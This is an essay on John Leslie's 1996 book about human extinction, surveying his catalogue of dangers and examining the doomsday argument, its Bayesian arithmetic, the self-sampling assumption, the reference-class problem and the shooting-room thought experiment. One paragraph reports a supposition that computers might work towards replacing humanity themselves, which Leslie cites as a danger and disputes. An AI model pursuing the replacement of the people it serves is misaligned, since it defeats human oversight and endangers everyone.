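# John Leslie's The End of the World and the Doomsday Argument

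## What is the book about, and which dangers does it describe?

*The End of the World: The Science and Ethics of Human Extinction* (1996), by the philosopher John Leslie, is about how humanity might die out and why that would matter. Leslie argues that war, pollution, disease and many less familiar dangers could plausibly kill off humanity within the next few centuries. He also argues that our place in the order of human births is a reason to think an early end more likely than a study of the dangers alone would suggest. Philosophers call this the doomsday argument. Leslie still gave humanity perhaps a 70 per cent chance of lasting another five hundred years.

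The book has an introduction and seven chapters. The first two chapters list the dangers, the third is about judging how large the risks are, and the fourth, "Why Prolong Human History?", deals with ethics. The next two set out and test the doomsday argument, and the last covers the prisoner's dilemma and nuclear revenge.

### Leslie and the origin of the argument

Leslie, born in India in 1940, went to Oxford on a scholarship in English literature, switched to psychology and philosophy, and then wrote advertising copy in London for a couple of years. The question of why there is a world at all drew him back to Oxford. His answer is that the world exists because it is good that it should. He told Kirk Lougheed in *An interview with John Leslie* (2025) that he had thought this idea was his own and was disgusted to find it in Plato. He spent his teaching career at the University of Guelph in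 Ontario.

Leslie came to the subject of extinction through cosmology. In the 1980s he wrote about "fine-tuning", the apparent fact that life could not have arisen if certain physical constants had been slightly different. One explanation is that very many universes exist, with different constants, and observers can find themselves only in those that permit observers. The Lifeboat Foundation's short profile, *John Leslie, M.Litt. (Oxford), F.R.S.C.*, connects this to the doomsday argument. If observers should expect to find themselves where observers are common, they should also expect to find themselves when observers are common. If the human race were going to fill the galaxy, nearly all humans would live in the future, and it would be odd to be living now.

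The British cosmologist Brandon Carter was the first to think of the argument, in the early 1980s, but he did not publish it. The physicist Frank Tipler told Leslie about it, and Leslie's immediate reaction was "What nonsense!" He later changed his mind, and Nick Bostrom's *The Doomsday Argument*, a chapter of his book *Anthropic Bias* (2002), credits Leslie with the first clear statement in print, in 1989. Ken Olum's *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers* (2002) lists this as "Risking the world's end", an article in the *Bulletin of the Canadian Nuclear Society*. Over the next few years Leslie defended the argument in *Mind*, *The Philosophical Quarterly* and *The Mathematical Intelligencer*, so his 1996 book brings together a dispute that was already well under way.

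Richard Gott, an astrophysicist at Princeton, meanwhile arrived at his own version of the argument and published it in *Nature* in 1993. His method uses only one number, the length of time something has lasted so far. If we are looking at a random moment in its whole life, there is a 95 per cent chance that between 2.5 and 97.5 per cent of that life is already over. At the lower limit, the future is 39 times as long as the past, and at the upper limit it is one thirty-ninth as long. For humanity, the method has to count births instead of years because the population has grown so much. With about 60 billion births so far, it predicts between 1.5 billion and 2.3 trillion more.

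Bostrom thinks Gott's version of the doomsday argument fails because it leaves out everything else we know. For example, someone who has helped load a truck with explosives to blow up Stonehenge tonight should not use its age to estimate how long it will last. Leslie avoids this mistake by starting with an estimate of the actual dangers and using birth order only to correct it, which is why his book includes two chapters on plagues and particle accelerators.

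### The terms

A person's *birth rank* is their place in the sequence of all human births, roughly the 60 billionth for people alive now. Leslie compares two hypotheses, *Doom Soon* and *Doom Delayed*. Under Doom Soon, humanity ends fairly soon; *Apocalypse not just now* (1999), Mark Greenberg's essay on the book in the London Review of Books, suggests 2150 as an example. Under Doom Delayed, humanity lasts long enough for vastly more people to be born, perhaps thousands of billions in all.

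The *prior probability* of a hypothesis is how likely it seems before we take some evidence into account, and the *posterior probability* is how likely it seems afterwards. By Bayes' theorem, the posterior odds equal the prior odds multiplied by how many times likelier the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true than if it were false. Greenberg's example is a street full of raised umbrellas as evidence of rain. Suppose I start with odds of 1 to 4 that it is raining, and umbrellas are fifty times likelier to be up in rain than in dry weather. The odds become 50 to 4, a probability of about 93 per cent. The change from prior to posterior is the *Bayesian shift*. In the doomsday argument the evidence is our birth rank, which Leslie treats much like the number on a ball drawn from an urn.

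Carter's *anthropic principle*, from 1974, is that what we can expect to observe is "restricted by the conditions necessary for our presence as observers". Even if almost every place in the universe were deadly, we would have to find ourselves in one that was not. So our position can be unusual without being surprising. In *The end is nigh* (1996), an essay he wrote to accompany the book, Leslie also uses the principle to warn against supposing that our position is more exceptional than it has to be for us to exist. Suppose 100,000 technological civilisations of similar size will arise in the history of the universe. If everybody in them believed they lived in the earliest, only about one person in 100,000 would be right.

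*Indeterminism* is the view that the present state of the world and its laws do not fix the future. This is a stronger claim than that we cannot predict the future. We cannot predict a roll of dice, but the way they leave the hand may fully determine how they land. Leslie thinks the world is probably indeterministic, and he grants in *Risking human extinction* (1999) that this weakens the doomsday argument.

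### The catalogue of dangers

Leslie sorts the dangers mainly by how much attention they already get. The Stanford engineer Ronald Bracewell copied out the list in his 1996 review for Times Higher Education, *Apocalypse sooner or later*.

| Group | Dangers |
|---|---|
| Well recognised | Nuclear war; biological war; chemical war; destruction of the ozone layer; greenhouse effect; poisoning by pollution; disease |
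| Often unrecognised, natural | Volcanic eruptions; asteroids and comets; an extreme ice age caused by passage through an interstellar cloud; a nearby supernova; other massive astronomical explosions; unpredictable breakdown of a complex system; something unknown |
| Often unrecognised, man-made | Unwillingness to rear children; genetic engineering; nanotechnology; computers; failure of some other technology that had become crucial to survival, perhaps in agriculture; a new big bang made in a laboratory; an all-destroying phase transition; annihilation by extraterrestrials; something unknown |
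| From philosophy | Threats associated with religions; Schopenhauer's pessimism; negative utilitarianism; the prisoner's dilemma |

Leslie classifies some dangers oddly, such as listing extraterrestrials among the man-made ones. Scholars now tend to sort dangers by origin. For example, ÓhÉigeartaigh, in *Extinction of the human species*, separates exogenous threats such as an asteroid impact from anthropogenic ones such as war or a physics accident. Leslie also includes two entries for "something unknown", acknowledging that a list drawn up in 1996 must be incomplete. Nobody can work out a probability for these two entries from evidence.

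Among the recognised dangers, Leslie thought the end of the Cold War had improved safety less than people supposed, because nuclear bombs still existed, more countries were acquiring them, and the danger of accidental war might be higher than ever. He also worried that genetic engineers could design a new disease, that an aggressor could spread it as an aerosol, and that the vaccine meant to protect the aggressor's own side might then fail. By his later essay *'Doom soon' scenarios* (2002), he considered biological war the most likely cause of extinction. His new example was a modified mousepox virus that Australian researchers had created by accident, which killed every mouse it infected.

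Leslie worried about damage to the ozone layer because people cannot shield the world's plants and animals from the extra ultraviolet light, least of all the ocean's phytoplankton. Events have gone better than he feared, as governments phased out most of the gases responsible under the Montreal Protocol of 1987 and the layer is slowly recovering. He also overestimated population growth, even for the time. He gave a doubling time of 35 years, which implies growth of 2 per cent a year, but Bracewell put growth in mid-1996 at 1.4 per cent, which implies a doubling time of about fifty years.

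A harder problem for the catalogue is that a catastrophe may fall short of extinction. To show what a new disease might do, Leslie cites myxomatosis, which killed all but two in every thousand infected rabbits when it first reached Australia. The same death rate among the 5.7 billion people of 1996 would have left more than eleven million alive. Unwillingness to rear children raises the same problem. According to John Reilly's review in *The Long View* (1998), Leslie points out that the human race would be extinct by 2400 if it had Germany's birth rate. At about 1.3 children per woman, roughly the German level of the time, each generation is a little over six-tenths the size of the one before. Thirteen such generations would reduce the population to around ten million by 2400, which is a collapse but not extinction. Leslie needs a further cause to eliminate the survivors, and for most of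 the familiar dangers it is not obvious what that would be. Pollution is one danger for which he addresses the objection directly. He replies to the suggestion that people in remote regions would survive by saying that some of pollution's effects are global.

### Four ways to leave no survivors

Leslie's main candidate for a global effect is runaway warming. He wrote that methane is, molecule for molecule, some 30 times as powerful a greenhouse gas as carbon dioxide, and that warming tundra and continental shelves could release huge amounts of it. The extra methane would cause more warming, which would release more methane. His 2002 essay adds other feedback loops. Heat kills vegetation, and the bare land then gets hotter. Water vapour now tends to form clouds that reflect more heat than they trap, but it might eventually start trapping more. For the worst case, he quotes James Lovelock,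 the scientist behind the Gaia hypothesis, who thought the Earth could heat up to nearly the boiling point of water.

A loop like this does not have to run away. If each degree of warming causes another half degree, an initial degree leads to a total of two (1 + ½ + ¼ and so on). Warming grows without limit only if each degree causes at least one more. The outcome therefore depends on the strength of the feedback, and Leslie complained that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, needing a consensus to sway politicians, had set the worst estimates aside. Toby Ord, who wrote a survey of extinction risks a generation after Leslie, lends him some support. Ord told the Los Angeles Review of Books that he had expected to rule out a runaway greenhouse immediately. He found very good papers arguing against the possibility for Earth, but could not call the question conclusively settled.

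The "all-destroying phase transition" in the table is a collapse of the vacuum. Leslie says most physicists believe that scalar fields fill what we call empty space. A scalar field has a strength at each point but no direction, so we would not notice one whose strength was the same everywhere. These fields determine the properties of every atom. The field might be stable, like a ball at the bottom of a valley, or *metastable*, like a ball in a hollow on a hillside, which stays put until something knocks it out. If it is metastable, a particle accelerator of high enough energy might create a tiny bubble in which the field had dropped to a lower energy. The bubble would spread at nearly the speed of light, destroying the Earth, the galaxy and whatever lay beyond, so moving to other stars would not protect us.

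Leslie accepts that there is good reason for thinking present experiments safe, since cosmic rays have been colliding for billions of years at energies far above those of any accelerator, by a factor of perhaps several million in 2002, without destroying the vacuum. The danger begins only if experimenters exceed the energies of those collisions. Some physicists thought this possible within two centuries, and the Nobel laureate Steven Weinberg had discussed using lasers to push single particles to far higher energies. Reilly dismissed the danger as imaginary. Leslie allowed that the fields might be stable or might not exist, but he still wanted caution enforced, since perhaps only the experiment itself could prove it harmless.

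Leslie warns that nanotechnology could produce very tiny machines, each carrying its own miniaturised computer, that can build many things, including copies of themselves. Forty doublings would turn one machine into a trillion. If nothing stopped the process, the machines could convert everything within reach into copies, the "grey goo calamity". Leslie compares this to a "green scum disaster", in which a genetically modified organism spreads in much the same way by ordinary reproduction and chokes out everything else. He expected grey goo to be two or three centuries away.

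Leslie thought full-sized computers were the nearer threat, partly because they control nuclear weapons, to a degree that governments keep secret, and run information systems whose breakdown could be catastrophic. Many researchers in artificial intelligence also expected computers to overtake humans during the twenty-first century, and several suggested that it might then be good for computers to replace us, since they would be smarter, happier and longer-lived. Leslie reports that at least one had announced he was working towards this, and that "the computers might soon be working towards it themselves." He objects that it is far from clear that a computer, however clever, would be conscious, and that without consciousness it could not have a life worth living, so people might hand the world over to successors for whom nothing was good or bad.

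### Why philosophy is on the list

Two of the philosophical dangers are doctrines that could make extinction look like an improvement. Pessimists who follow Schopenhauer hold that life contains so much suffering that it would be better not to exist. Negative utilitarians hold that only reducing suffering matters, and a planet without people has no human suffering.

Leslie was at least as worried by the milder, more respectable view that extinction would wrong nobody. He complained that many philosophers treat ethics as a way of reducing conflict between whatever people happen to exist. On such a theory, someone who will never exist cannot have a right to be born. Jan Narveson (1983) defends a similar position. He argues that people who do not exist cannot take part in a social contract or hold rights against us. Utilitarians could justify a duty to continue the species if they added up total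 happiness, but not if they counted only the people who will actually exist. Narveson concludes that the survival of the species is a shared human interest, not a moral requirement. Leslie counted such doctrines as another threat to survival, "assuming that anyone listened to philosophers".

His answer rests on the theory of value he had held since his youth. On this theory, something can be good, and its absence a misfortune, even if nobody has a right to it or a duty to produce it. His example is the pleasure of a dinosaur basking in the sun. A future full of worthwhile lives would be good in this way, and losing it would be a misfortune even if nobody were left to complain. In the book he uses this idea to criticize John Rawls's theory of justice. As Reilly reports the criticism, Rawls's theory requires us to treat people fairly but gives no reason to prefer a large population to a small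 one, or even to none.

Some philosophers doubt that there can be value of that kind. David Hume thought that moral talk expresses our feelings, and his modern follower J. L. Mackie thought that objective values would be too strange to believe in. Leslie replied to Lougheed that eyes and microscopes show us how a thing is made up but could never show whether it ought to exist. Our inability to see value is therefore no evidence against it. This seems right, but it only answers an objection and doesn't prove that such value exists. Leslie admitted that intrinsic value might be "as fictitious as dragons".

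Whether possible future people count matters less in practice than Leslie's language suggests for some dangers, but a great deal for others. A war that killed everyone alive would be monstrous on Narveson's view too, because it would kill billions of people who wanted to live. The theories disagree about extinction without victims, such as through a gradual refusal to have children, and about how much to spend on reducing a small risk. If only people who will actually exist count, a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction is about as bad as a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing everybody now alive. If possible future people count as well, it could be thousands or millions of times worse.

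The prisoner's dilemma, which Leslie returns to in the last chapter, does not depend on an unusual theory of value. In the standard case, two players can each cooperate or betray the other. Each does better by betraying, whatever the other does, so two players who reason this way both betray, and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Two nuclear powers choosing whether to disarm or arm can face the same dilemma. If being rational means always taking the option that is better for oneself whatever the other does, rational governments in this position will arm against each other even though both would prefer that neither did.

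A threat of nuclear retaliation protects a country only if its enemies believe it. But once the enemy's missiles have landed, carrying out the threat saves nobody, and the second strike might wipe out humanity when it could have survived the first.

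## How does the argument get from an urn to the future of humanity?

Leslie explains the doomsday argument with lotteries. In one example, which Reilly reports in *The Long View*, you have entered a lottery and think it 98 per cent likely that the urn holds 1,000 names and 2 per cent likely that it holds 10. Your name is then among the first three drawn. You should now think the urn more likely to have held 10 names than 1,000.

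Bayes' theorem gives the size of the change. The prior odds on the small lottery are 2 to 98. Your name has a 3 in 10 chance of being among the first three drawn if the urn holds 10 names, and a 3 in 1,000 chance if it holds 1,000. The first chance is a hundred times the second, so the odds become 200 to 98, a probability of about 67 per cent that the lottery is the small one.

Bostrom (1996), in *Investigations into the Doomsday Argument*, argues that coming out third is evidence for a small lottery because that result is more probable if the lottery is small than if it is large. This answers the natural objection that any particular place in a lottery of 1,000 is improbable, so coming out third needs no special explanation. The improbability is not evidence by itself. It also matters that the draw could have favoured the other hypothesis, since if your name had come out 400th, you would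 have known that the lottery was large.

### From names to people

Bostrom's *The Doomsday Argument* gives the best-known version of Leslie's calculation for humanity. Suppose that either 200 billion or 200 trillion humans will ever live, and that, based only on the dangers humanity faces, you give the smaller total a probability of 5 per cent and the larger 95 per cent. Your birth rank is about 60 billion. If you were equally likely to have any rank, your chance of having that exact rank would be 1 in 200 billion under the first hypothesis and 1 in 200 trillion under the second. The first chance is 1,000 times the second, so odds of 5 to 95 become 5,000 to 95, and the probability of the smaller total rises to about 98 per cent.

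Leslie tends to work with shares of the population instead of exact ranks. In his 1996 essay, he estimates that roughly one in ten of all humans so far are still alive. If humanity ended soon, you would belong to a fairly ordinary tenth of the species. If it lasted many more centuries at its present size, perhaps only one human in 10,000 would have lived when you did, and if it colonised the galaxy, maybe fewer than one in ten million. One in ten is a thousand times one in 10,000, so comparing an early end with many more centuries at the present size happens to give the same factor as Bostrom's.

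In reality, many totals are possible, and the rule extends to them. We rule out every total below 60 billion, divide the prior probability of each remaining total by that total, and scale the results so that they add up to one. The figures below are only an illustration, based on Bostrom's example with 15 percentage points of probability moved to a middle hypothesis.

| Total births | Prior | Prior divided by total (in trillions) | Posterior |
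|---|---|---|---|
| 200 billion | 5% | 25 | 76% |
| 2 trillion | 15% | 7.5 | 23% |
| 200 trillion | 80% | 0.4 | 1% |

The probability of the largest total still falls sharply, but the probability of the middle one rises, and the smallest ends up well below 98 per cent. The 98 per cent figure depends a good deal on comparing only two hypotheses, with totals a thousandfold apart.

### A shift, with no date attached

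Leslie claims only that the probability of Doom Soon should go up, and how high it ends up depends on where it began. If the odds are multiplied by 1,000, a prior probability of one in a thousand becomes about 50 per cent, but a prior of one in a million becomes only about 0.1 per cent. Somebody with very strong evidence that humanity was safe could therefore accept the whole argument and still think Doom Soon unlikely.

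The argument gives no date either, because it counts births instead of years. Bostrom considers a population that settles at 12 billion people who each live 80 years. There would then be 150 million births a year, and the 140 billion births needed to go from a total of 60 billion to 200 billion would take more than nine hundred years. Bostrom's *A Primer on the Doomsday Argument* pairs the total of 200 billion with extinction in the next century, but that would require 1.4 billion births a year, around ten times the present number. If the population instead fell to about eleven million and stayed there, 140 billion births could take a million years. To conclude that little time is left because few births remain, Leslie assumes that the birth rate will stay near its present level or rise. Greenberg calls this assumption dubious in the London Review of Books.

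Precautions are still worthwhile if the argument is right. Disarming or watching for asteroids lowers the prior probability of Doom Soon, and the posterior odds fall in almost exactly the same proportion. Leslie hoped that people who came to think the risks were larger would work harder to reduce them.

Gott's version differs on this point. *Blurring Out Cosmic Puzzles* (2014) traces both versions to the same Copernican idea, that we should not assume we occupy a special place, but Gott gets a forecast from that idea alone. According to Bostrom, Gott put the chance that we will colonise the galaxy at about one in a billion, reasoning that colonisation would mean at least a billion times more people in the future than in the past. If we learned that a fleet of colony ships had already left, Leslie's prior for a long future would rise, but Gott's figure would not change.

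### Why treat yourself as a random human?

Everything so far depends on the ratio of 1,000, which depends on treating your birth rank like a name drawn from an urn. Nobody actually drew you from an urn, so this treatment needs a justification. Leslie's principle is that people with no reason to believe their position is special should suppose it "fairly typical rather than highly untypical". Bostrom made this more exact and named it the *self-sampling assumption*. Under this assumption, you should reason as if you were a random sample from all the observers in your reference class, the group to which you compare yourself.

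His *Primer* begins with an easy case. A hundred people sit in a hundred cubicles, ninety blue on the outside and ten red, and each person has to guess the colour of their own. If everyone reasons as a random member of the group and bets on blue, ninety win. If everyone tosses a coin, about fifty win. In a second case the cubicles are numbered, and a fair coin decides whether all hundred have occupants or only the first ten. You step outside and find that yours is number 7. You were certain to find a number from 1 to 10 if there are only ten people, but had a one in ten chance if there are a hundred. So the probability that there are only ten people rises from 50 to about 91 per cent.

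Birth order involves time, which the cubicles leave out. Many people feel that they could not have been among humans who do not exist yet, and that it therefore makes no sense to treat themselves as a random choice from a group that includes future humans. Leslie replies with a story about emeralds. Experimenters plan to give an emerald to each of three people in one century and to each of 5,000 people in a later one. You receive an emerald and know the plan, but you do not know which century you live in. If it is the earlier one, the 5,000 have not been born yet. If everyone with an emerald bet on the earlier century, three would win and 5,000 would lose, so the sensible bet is on the later century, which has a probability of 5,000 in 5,003.

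This answers the worry about time well. But the plan fixes the size of both groups in advance, and you only have to work out which group you are in. In the doomsday argument, you know your place and want to infer how many people will come later. If nothing yet settles that number, the story supports the argument less, which is why indeterminism troubles Leslie.

Another of his thought experiments is closer to what he needs. In the version Bostrom gives, you are in an isolation chamber and have forgotten your birth rank. You think it equally probable that few humans will ever live and that many will. Call a rank "early" if it is low enough to be possible on either hypothesis, and "late" if it is possible only when there are many humans. A late rank would prove that there are many. All the probability of "few" must therefore come from cases in which your rank is early:

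*P(few) = P(few given early) × P(early)*

*P(few given early) = P(few) ÷ P(early)*

If you accept the description of the chamber and were not already certain that your rank would be early, then P(early) is less than one, so learning that your rank is early must raise the probability of "few".

The derivation does not fix the size of the shift, though. If the total number of humans is equally likely to be 200 billion ("few") or 200 trillion ("many"), the self-sampling assumption gives you a one in a thousand chance of an early rank under "many". Learning that your rank is early then raises the probability of "few" from 50 to 99.9 per cent. Someone who thought an early rank 90 per cent likely even under "many" would raise it only to about 53 per cent. The equal priors can also be disputed, since on the self-indication assumption your being in the chamber at all already favours "many".

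### We already know when we live

Outside the chamber, nobody learns their birth rank as a piece of news. In 1996 Bostrom thought this made no real difference, because what matters is whether you have taken a fact fully into account. Someone who has never heard of the doomsday argument presumably hasn't taken their birth rank into account when thinking about the future.

By 2002 he was less sure. In *The Doomsday Argument* he imagines a Mr Simpson who draws ball number 7 from an urn that holds either ten balls or a million, and who obstinately insists that the two are still equally likely. We can persuade him by asking what chance he would have given to a 7 before he looked, first if he had known that the urn held ten balls, and then if he had known that it held a million. He can see that the answers are one in ten and one in a million, and he can calculate the new odds from those.

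To persuade a doomsday sceptic in the same way, we would have to describe a situation in which she knows everything relevant about the dangers humanity faces but has no idea of her birth rank. Such a situation is hard to think of, because anyone who can judge the risks from nuclear missiles and genetic engineering knows roughly what stage of history she lives in. Bostrom tries supposing that the universe contains a million intelligent species, so that she cannot tell how many observers came before her. But she would still know that she was about the 60 billionth human, and she could refuse to treat that position as random. He concludes that people who don't already find the doomsday probabilities intuitive can reasonably remain unconvinced until somebody finds a better case.

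This seems to me the weakest joint in the argument as Leslie presents it.

The emerald and chamber examples both start with someone who does not know their position, whereas we know ours. But giving up the self-sampling assumption altogether would also mean losing it in cosmology. Bostrom points out in *The Doomsday Argument, Adam & Eve, UN++, and Quantum Joe* that the assumption plays a part in working out what cosmological models predict we should observe, and that it looks much more plausible there.

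### Couldn't an ancient Roman have said the same?

A Roman could have argued that the end was probably near, because he would be extraordinarily early in human history if humanity had a long future. Humanity has survived for many centuries since then. Reilly thinks this may be the chief objection to the argument, and he reports two replies from Leslie.

The first is that the Roman would have reasoned well and been unlucky. In any long history some people have to come early, and they will be misled if they assume they are typical. If every human who ever lives bets that they are not among the first 1 per cent, 99 per cent of them will win, so the bet is reasonable even though the first 1 per cent lose it.

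The Roman may not even have been wrong. Estimates of ancient populations are rough, but they commonly place about half of all births so far before Roman times. A Roman who concluded that total births would probably stay within ten times the number up to his own day would still be right today. He would have gone wrong only if he had converted births into years using the birth rate of his own time.

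Leslie's second reply is that the population explosion of the last two centuries has changed the odds, and that we have better grounds for the argument than the Roman did. Reilly answers "maybe". Growth makes no difference to the calculation itself. For totals of 200 billion and 200 trillion, the factor is 1,000 for anyone whose rank is below 200 billion, Roman or modern. But growth does change how many years a given number of births takes. At perhaps ten million births a year, a plausible figure for the Roman world, another 100 billion births would have taken ten thousand years, while at 150 million a year they take less than seven hundred.

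### Who counts as human?

A person's birth rank depends on who else is counted, and it is not obvious who should be, a difficulty known as the reference-class problem. The count might include Neanderthals, thinking machines, or descendants so altered that we would hardly recognise them.

Leslie suggests in the book that "perhaps nothing too much hangs on" who counts as human. He writes that the argument can warn us about the next few centuries alone, since these would be heavily populated if no disaster came. He also sees little chance that people will by then have transferred human thought processes to machines in a way that would lead anyone to call the machines human. Bostrom replied in 2002 that many people who had thought seriously about the matter expected machines with human-level thought before 2050. In 2026 machines match or surpass people at much intellectual work, which supports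 Bostrom's doubt. But nobody has transferred a person's thinking to a machine, and few people would call the machines human.

Leslie also has a more general answer, which *A Third Route to the Doomsday Argument* (Franceschi 2009) sets out. If you draw a red ball from an urn with balls of several colours, you can treat it as a red ball and ask how many red balls there are, or as a red-or-green ball and ask how many of those there are. Bayes' theorem works either way, with a different prior for each question. Similarly, Leslie thinks we may count descendants with three arms or godlike intelligence as human if we are interested in their survival, and leave them out if we aren't. His one reservation is that the class should not be extremely wide or narrow.

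The end of a class therefore need not be a catastrophe. Franceschi points out that our subspecies could disappear because a more advanced one had descended from it, in which case the narrow class would end but the wider human species would go on.

Some reference classes give absurd results. Suppose you compare yourself only with people born in the same week as you or later. If humanity lasted another century, you would be exceptionally early in this class, so it might seem that you should have expected the world to end in the week of your birth. Leslie, crediting Carter, answers by adjusting the prior. Anyone who knew human history would have thought it extremely unlikely that humanity would end in that particular week, and the conclusion is therefore not frightening. But a century contains about 5,200 weeks, so with steady births the odds on extinction in that week still rise by a factor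 of about 5,200, only because of the choice of class.

Bostrom's counterexample rules out adjusting the prior. Suppose you are convinced that the class of people who know that Francis Crick and James Watson discovered the structure of DNA will die out exactly when humanity does, and you think there is a 25 per cent chance that this will happen before 2100. Then "humanity ends before 2100" and "the people who know about the discovery die out before 2100" are the same hypothesis for you, so they must have the same prior, but the two classes produce different posteriors.

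Suppose, using invented numbers, that 70 billion humans will have lived if the end comes by 2100, and 140 billion if it comes later. Suppose also that 5 billion people will have known about Crick and Watson in the first case and 40 billion in the second, since far more of those born in future will have had the chance to learn about them. Counting yourself as a random human doubles the odds of the early end, raising its probability from 25 to 40 per cent. Counting yourself as a random person who knows about Crick and Watson multiplies the original odds by eight, raising the probability to about 73 per cent.

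The comparison with coloured balls does not help here. Questions about red balls and about red-or-green balls have different answers because they are different questions. In the DNA case, the question and the evidence stay the same, yet the answer still depends on which description of yourself you pick. Leslie's ban on extreme classes would not obviously exclude the class in the DNA case, which could include billions of people.

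Bostrom concludes that a reference class can be too wide, for instance if it includes rocks, or too narrow, for instance if it leaves out everyone born before you. He also concludes that nobody can use two classes in the same calculation without contradiction. Many classes are neither too wide nor too narrow, and he thinks the choice among them is partly subjective. So two people who agree about every danger in Leslie's catalogue could still disagree about how much their birth rank should raise their fears, without either being mistaken.

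## How does Leslie arrive at a 70 per cent chance of survival, and what has indeterminism to do with it?

Bostrom's illustrative calculation raised the risk of Doom Soon from 5 per cent to 98 per cent. Leslie also started from 5 per cent but reached only 30 per cent, which he attributes to indeterminism.

Leslie gives the figure loosely. In a sentence from the book that Bracewell quotes in Times Higher Education, he "feels inclined to say" that humanity has an "encouragingly high" chance of lasting another five hundred years, "perhaps as high as 70 per cent". He had sounded gloomier in an essay of February 1996, a month before the book came out. There he wrote that he had first put the risk of extinction within five centuries at about 5 per cent, and that the doomsday argument had moved him to 40. The essay does not mention indeterminism, which might explain why its estimate is ten points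 above the 30 per cent risk implied by the book, though figures this rough could easily differ for no particular reason.

Leslie's 70 per cent figure combines the risk from the dangers with the risk added by the doomsday argument. He explained the breakdown privately to the philosopher Quentin Smith. Smith (1998), in *John Leslie, The End Of The World*, reports in a note that Leslie put the risk at 5 per cent before considering the argument and 30 per cent after. Leslie did not go higher because he believed that the universe might well be indeterministic to a significant extent.

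Five-sixths of Leslie's 30 per cent risk comes from our birth rank. Someone who accepted everything he wrote about plagues and particle accelerators, but rejected the doomsday argument, would give humanity a 95 per cent chance of lasting five centuries. The publisher's blurb exaggerates both the likelihood and the urgency when it says that we are "probably" in imminent danger of extinction. Leslie's estimate is alarming, but it is a 30 per cent risk over five centuries.

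### Where the 5 per cent came from

Leslie called the 5 per cent a "guesstimate" that he had not "pulled out of thin air" but had based on an overall impression formed after going through the dangers. Bracewell complained that after so much discussion of risk assessment, Leslie never combined the separate risks mathematically. Leslie's stated reason for not doing so was that the total risk "cannot possibly exceed 100 per cent".

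Adding up the risks can give a total over 100 per cent. The standard way to combine independent risks avoids this by multiplying the chances of surviving each one. Twenty dangers of 5 per cent each add up to 100 per cent, but the chance of surviving all twenty is 0.95 to the power of 20, or about 36 per cent. Bracewell pointed out that you can do this year by year to work out a life expectancy, as actuaries do.

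Humanity's life expectancy depends heavily on how the risk is spread over time. Spread evenly over five hundred years, a 30 per cent risk is about 1 in 1,400 a year, and if that rate continued for ever, humanity could expect to last about another 1,400 years. But Leslie thought the risk was uneven. Andreas Mogensen (2019), in *Doomsday rings twice*, quotes him as calling the next century and a half "a period of grave danger" and as giving humanity an "excellent chance" of many further millennia if it got through. If the whole 30 per cent falls in those 150 years, the yearly risk is about 1 in 420 during that period and close to nothing afterwards, and the life expectancy is far longer.

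Bracewell was therefore right that a single figure for five centuries leaves out a lot. But his method would have needed a probability for every danger, including the two entries for "something unknown", and an estimate of how the dangers interact, and nobody had those numbers. A nuclear war, for example, could make the release of an engineered disease more likely.

### Why an open future would matter

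An urn already holds a definite number of balls when you draw from it. If determinism is true, there is likewise already a definite total of people who will ever be born, even though nobody can work it out, and your birth rank could be evidence about that total.

If indeterminism is true, the number of humans who will ever have existed may still be open. Whether humanity survives the next century could depend on chance events that have not happened yet, such as a mutation in a virus. Leslie (1997), in *Observer-relative chances and the doomsday argument*, grants that there would then be no suitably guaranteed "fact of the matter" about that number, and that this weakens the argument. There would be no completed collection of humans for you to be a random member of.

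The words "suitably guaranteed" matter because some philosophers think it can be true today that a coin will land heads tomorrow, even if nothing about today makes it so. On that view, there could be a true total of all humans who will ever live even in an indeterministic world. Leslie therefore needs the further claim that only a total already guaranteed by the present can play the part of the number of balls in the urn.

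### The shooting room

Leslie tests this claim mainly with a thought experiment called the shooting room. An executioner calls one person into a room and throws two dice. If they show a double six, he shoots everyone in the room and the game ends. Otherwise everyone leaves unharmed, and he calls in a new batch of people, ten times the size of the last, and throws again. The supply of people and the size of the room are both unlimited.

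Suppose he calls you in. The chance of a double six is 1 in 36, so you will probably survive. But a double six is bound to come eventually, and whenever it does, the last batch will contain at least 90 per cent of everyone who ever entered. If the game ends in the third round, for example, he shoots 100 people out of 111. Should you put your chance of being shot at 1 in 36 or at 90 per cent?

The batches represent the generations of a growing population, and the dice represent each generation's risk of extinction. If the population keeps multiplying until the end, most people who ever live will belong to the last generations, no matter how small the risk in each.

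Leslie thinks the answer depends on whether the fall of the dice is determined. If it is fully determined, "you must expect disaster", because disaster comes to over 90 per cent of the people who are ever in your situation. If it is radically indeterministic, nothing yet settles the result, and you should put the chance of disaster at 1 in 36. He thinks the real world probably lies between these cases, so the doomsday argument keeps some of its force.

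### Does it matter whether the dice are determined?

William Eckhardt, a trader who had already criticised the doomsday argument in *Mind*, disagreed in "A Shooting-Room View of Doomsday" (1997). He held that anyone entering the room has a 1 in 36 chance of dying either way, not a 90 per cent chance. The 90 per cent is the proportion of all players who have died once the game is over. It is that high because the game always stops on a loss, when the largest batch is in the room.

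A shorter game makes this easier to see. Suppose the executioner stops after two rounds even without a double six, and plays 1,296 such games in which double sixes come up exactly once in every 36 throws. In the first round 1,296 people enter, and he shoots 36 of them. The other 1,260 games go on to a second round with ten people each, which makes 12,600 people, and he throws 35 double sixes and shoots 350 people. Altogether he shoots 386 out of 13,896 people, which is exactly 1 in 36. But in the 71 games that ended in a shooting, he shot 386 of the 421 people who entered, or about 92 per cent.

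This count does not depend on whether the dice rolls are determined. If the executioner had thrown all the dice the day before and sealed the results in envelopes, 1 in 36 would still be the figure to bet on. The higher figure is right only for someone who has learned that their game ended in a shooting. Greenberg makes the general point in the London Review of Books that the randomness that matters for probability is unpredictability given what we know, not indeterminacy in the world. He also warns that the overall rate in a population need not match any individual's chances. A larger share of Floridians than of Georgians could die each year even if Florida were safer at every age, because Florida's population is older.

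The original game is harder because it has no last round. A double six will eventually turn up with probability 1, so hearing that it has does not seem to be news. In *The Shooting-Room Paradox and Conditionalizing on Measurably Challenged Sets*, Bartha and Hitchcock (1999) imagine that the executioner calls in George, and that George's mother, Tracy, later hears that the game is over but not whether he survived. It seems that George should put his chance of death at 1 in 36 and that Tracy should put it at 90 per cent.

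Bartha and Hitchcock's solution depends on how the executioner chooses people. Suppose everyone in an infinite population has a number, and he calls them in order. Ordinary probability theory cannot give George the same chance of having each number, because the chances would add up to zero if each were zero, and to infinity if each were anything more. So low numbers have to be more likely than very high ones, and they prove that any such bias brings Tracy's figure down to exactly 1 in 36.

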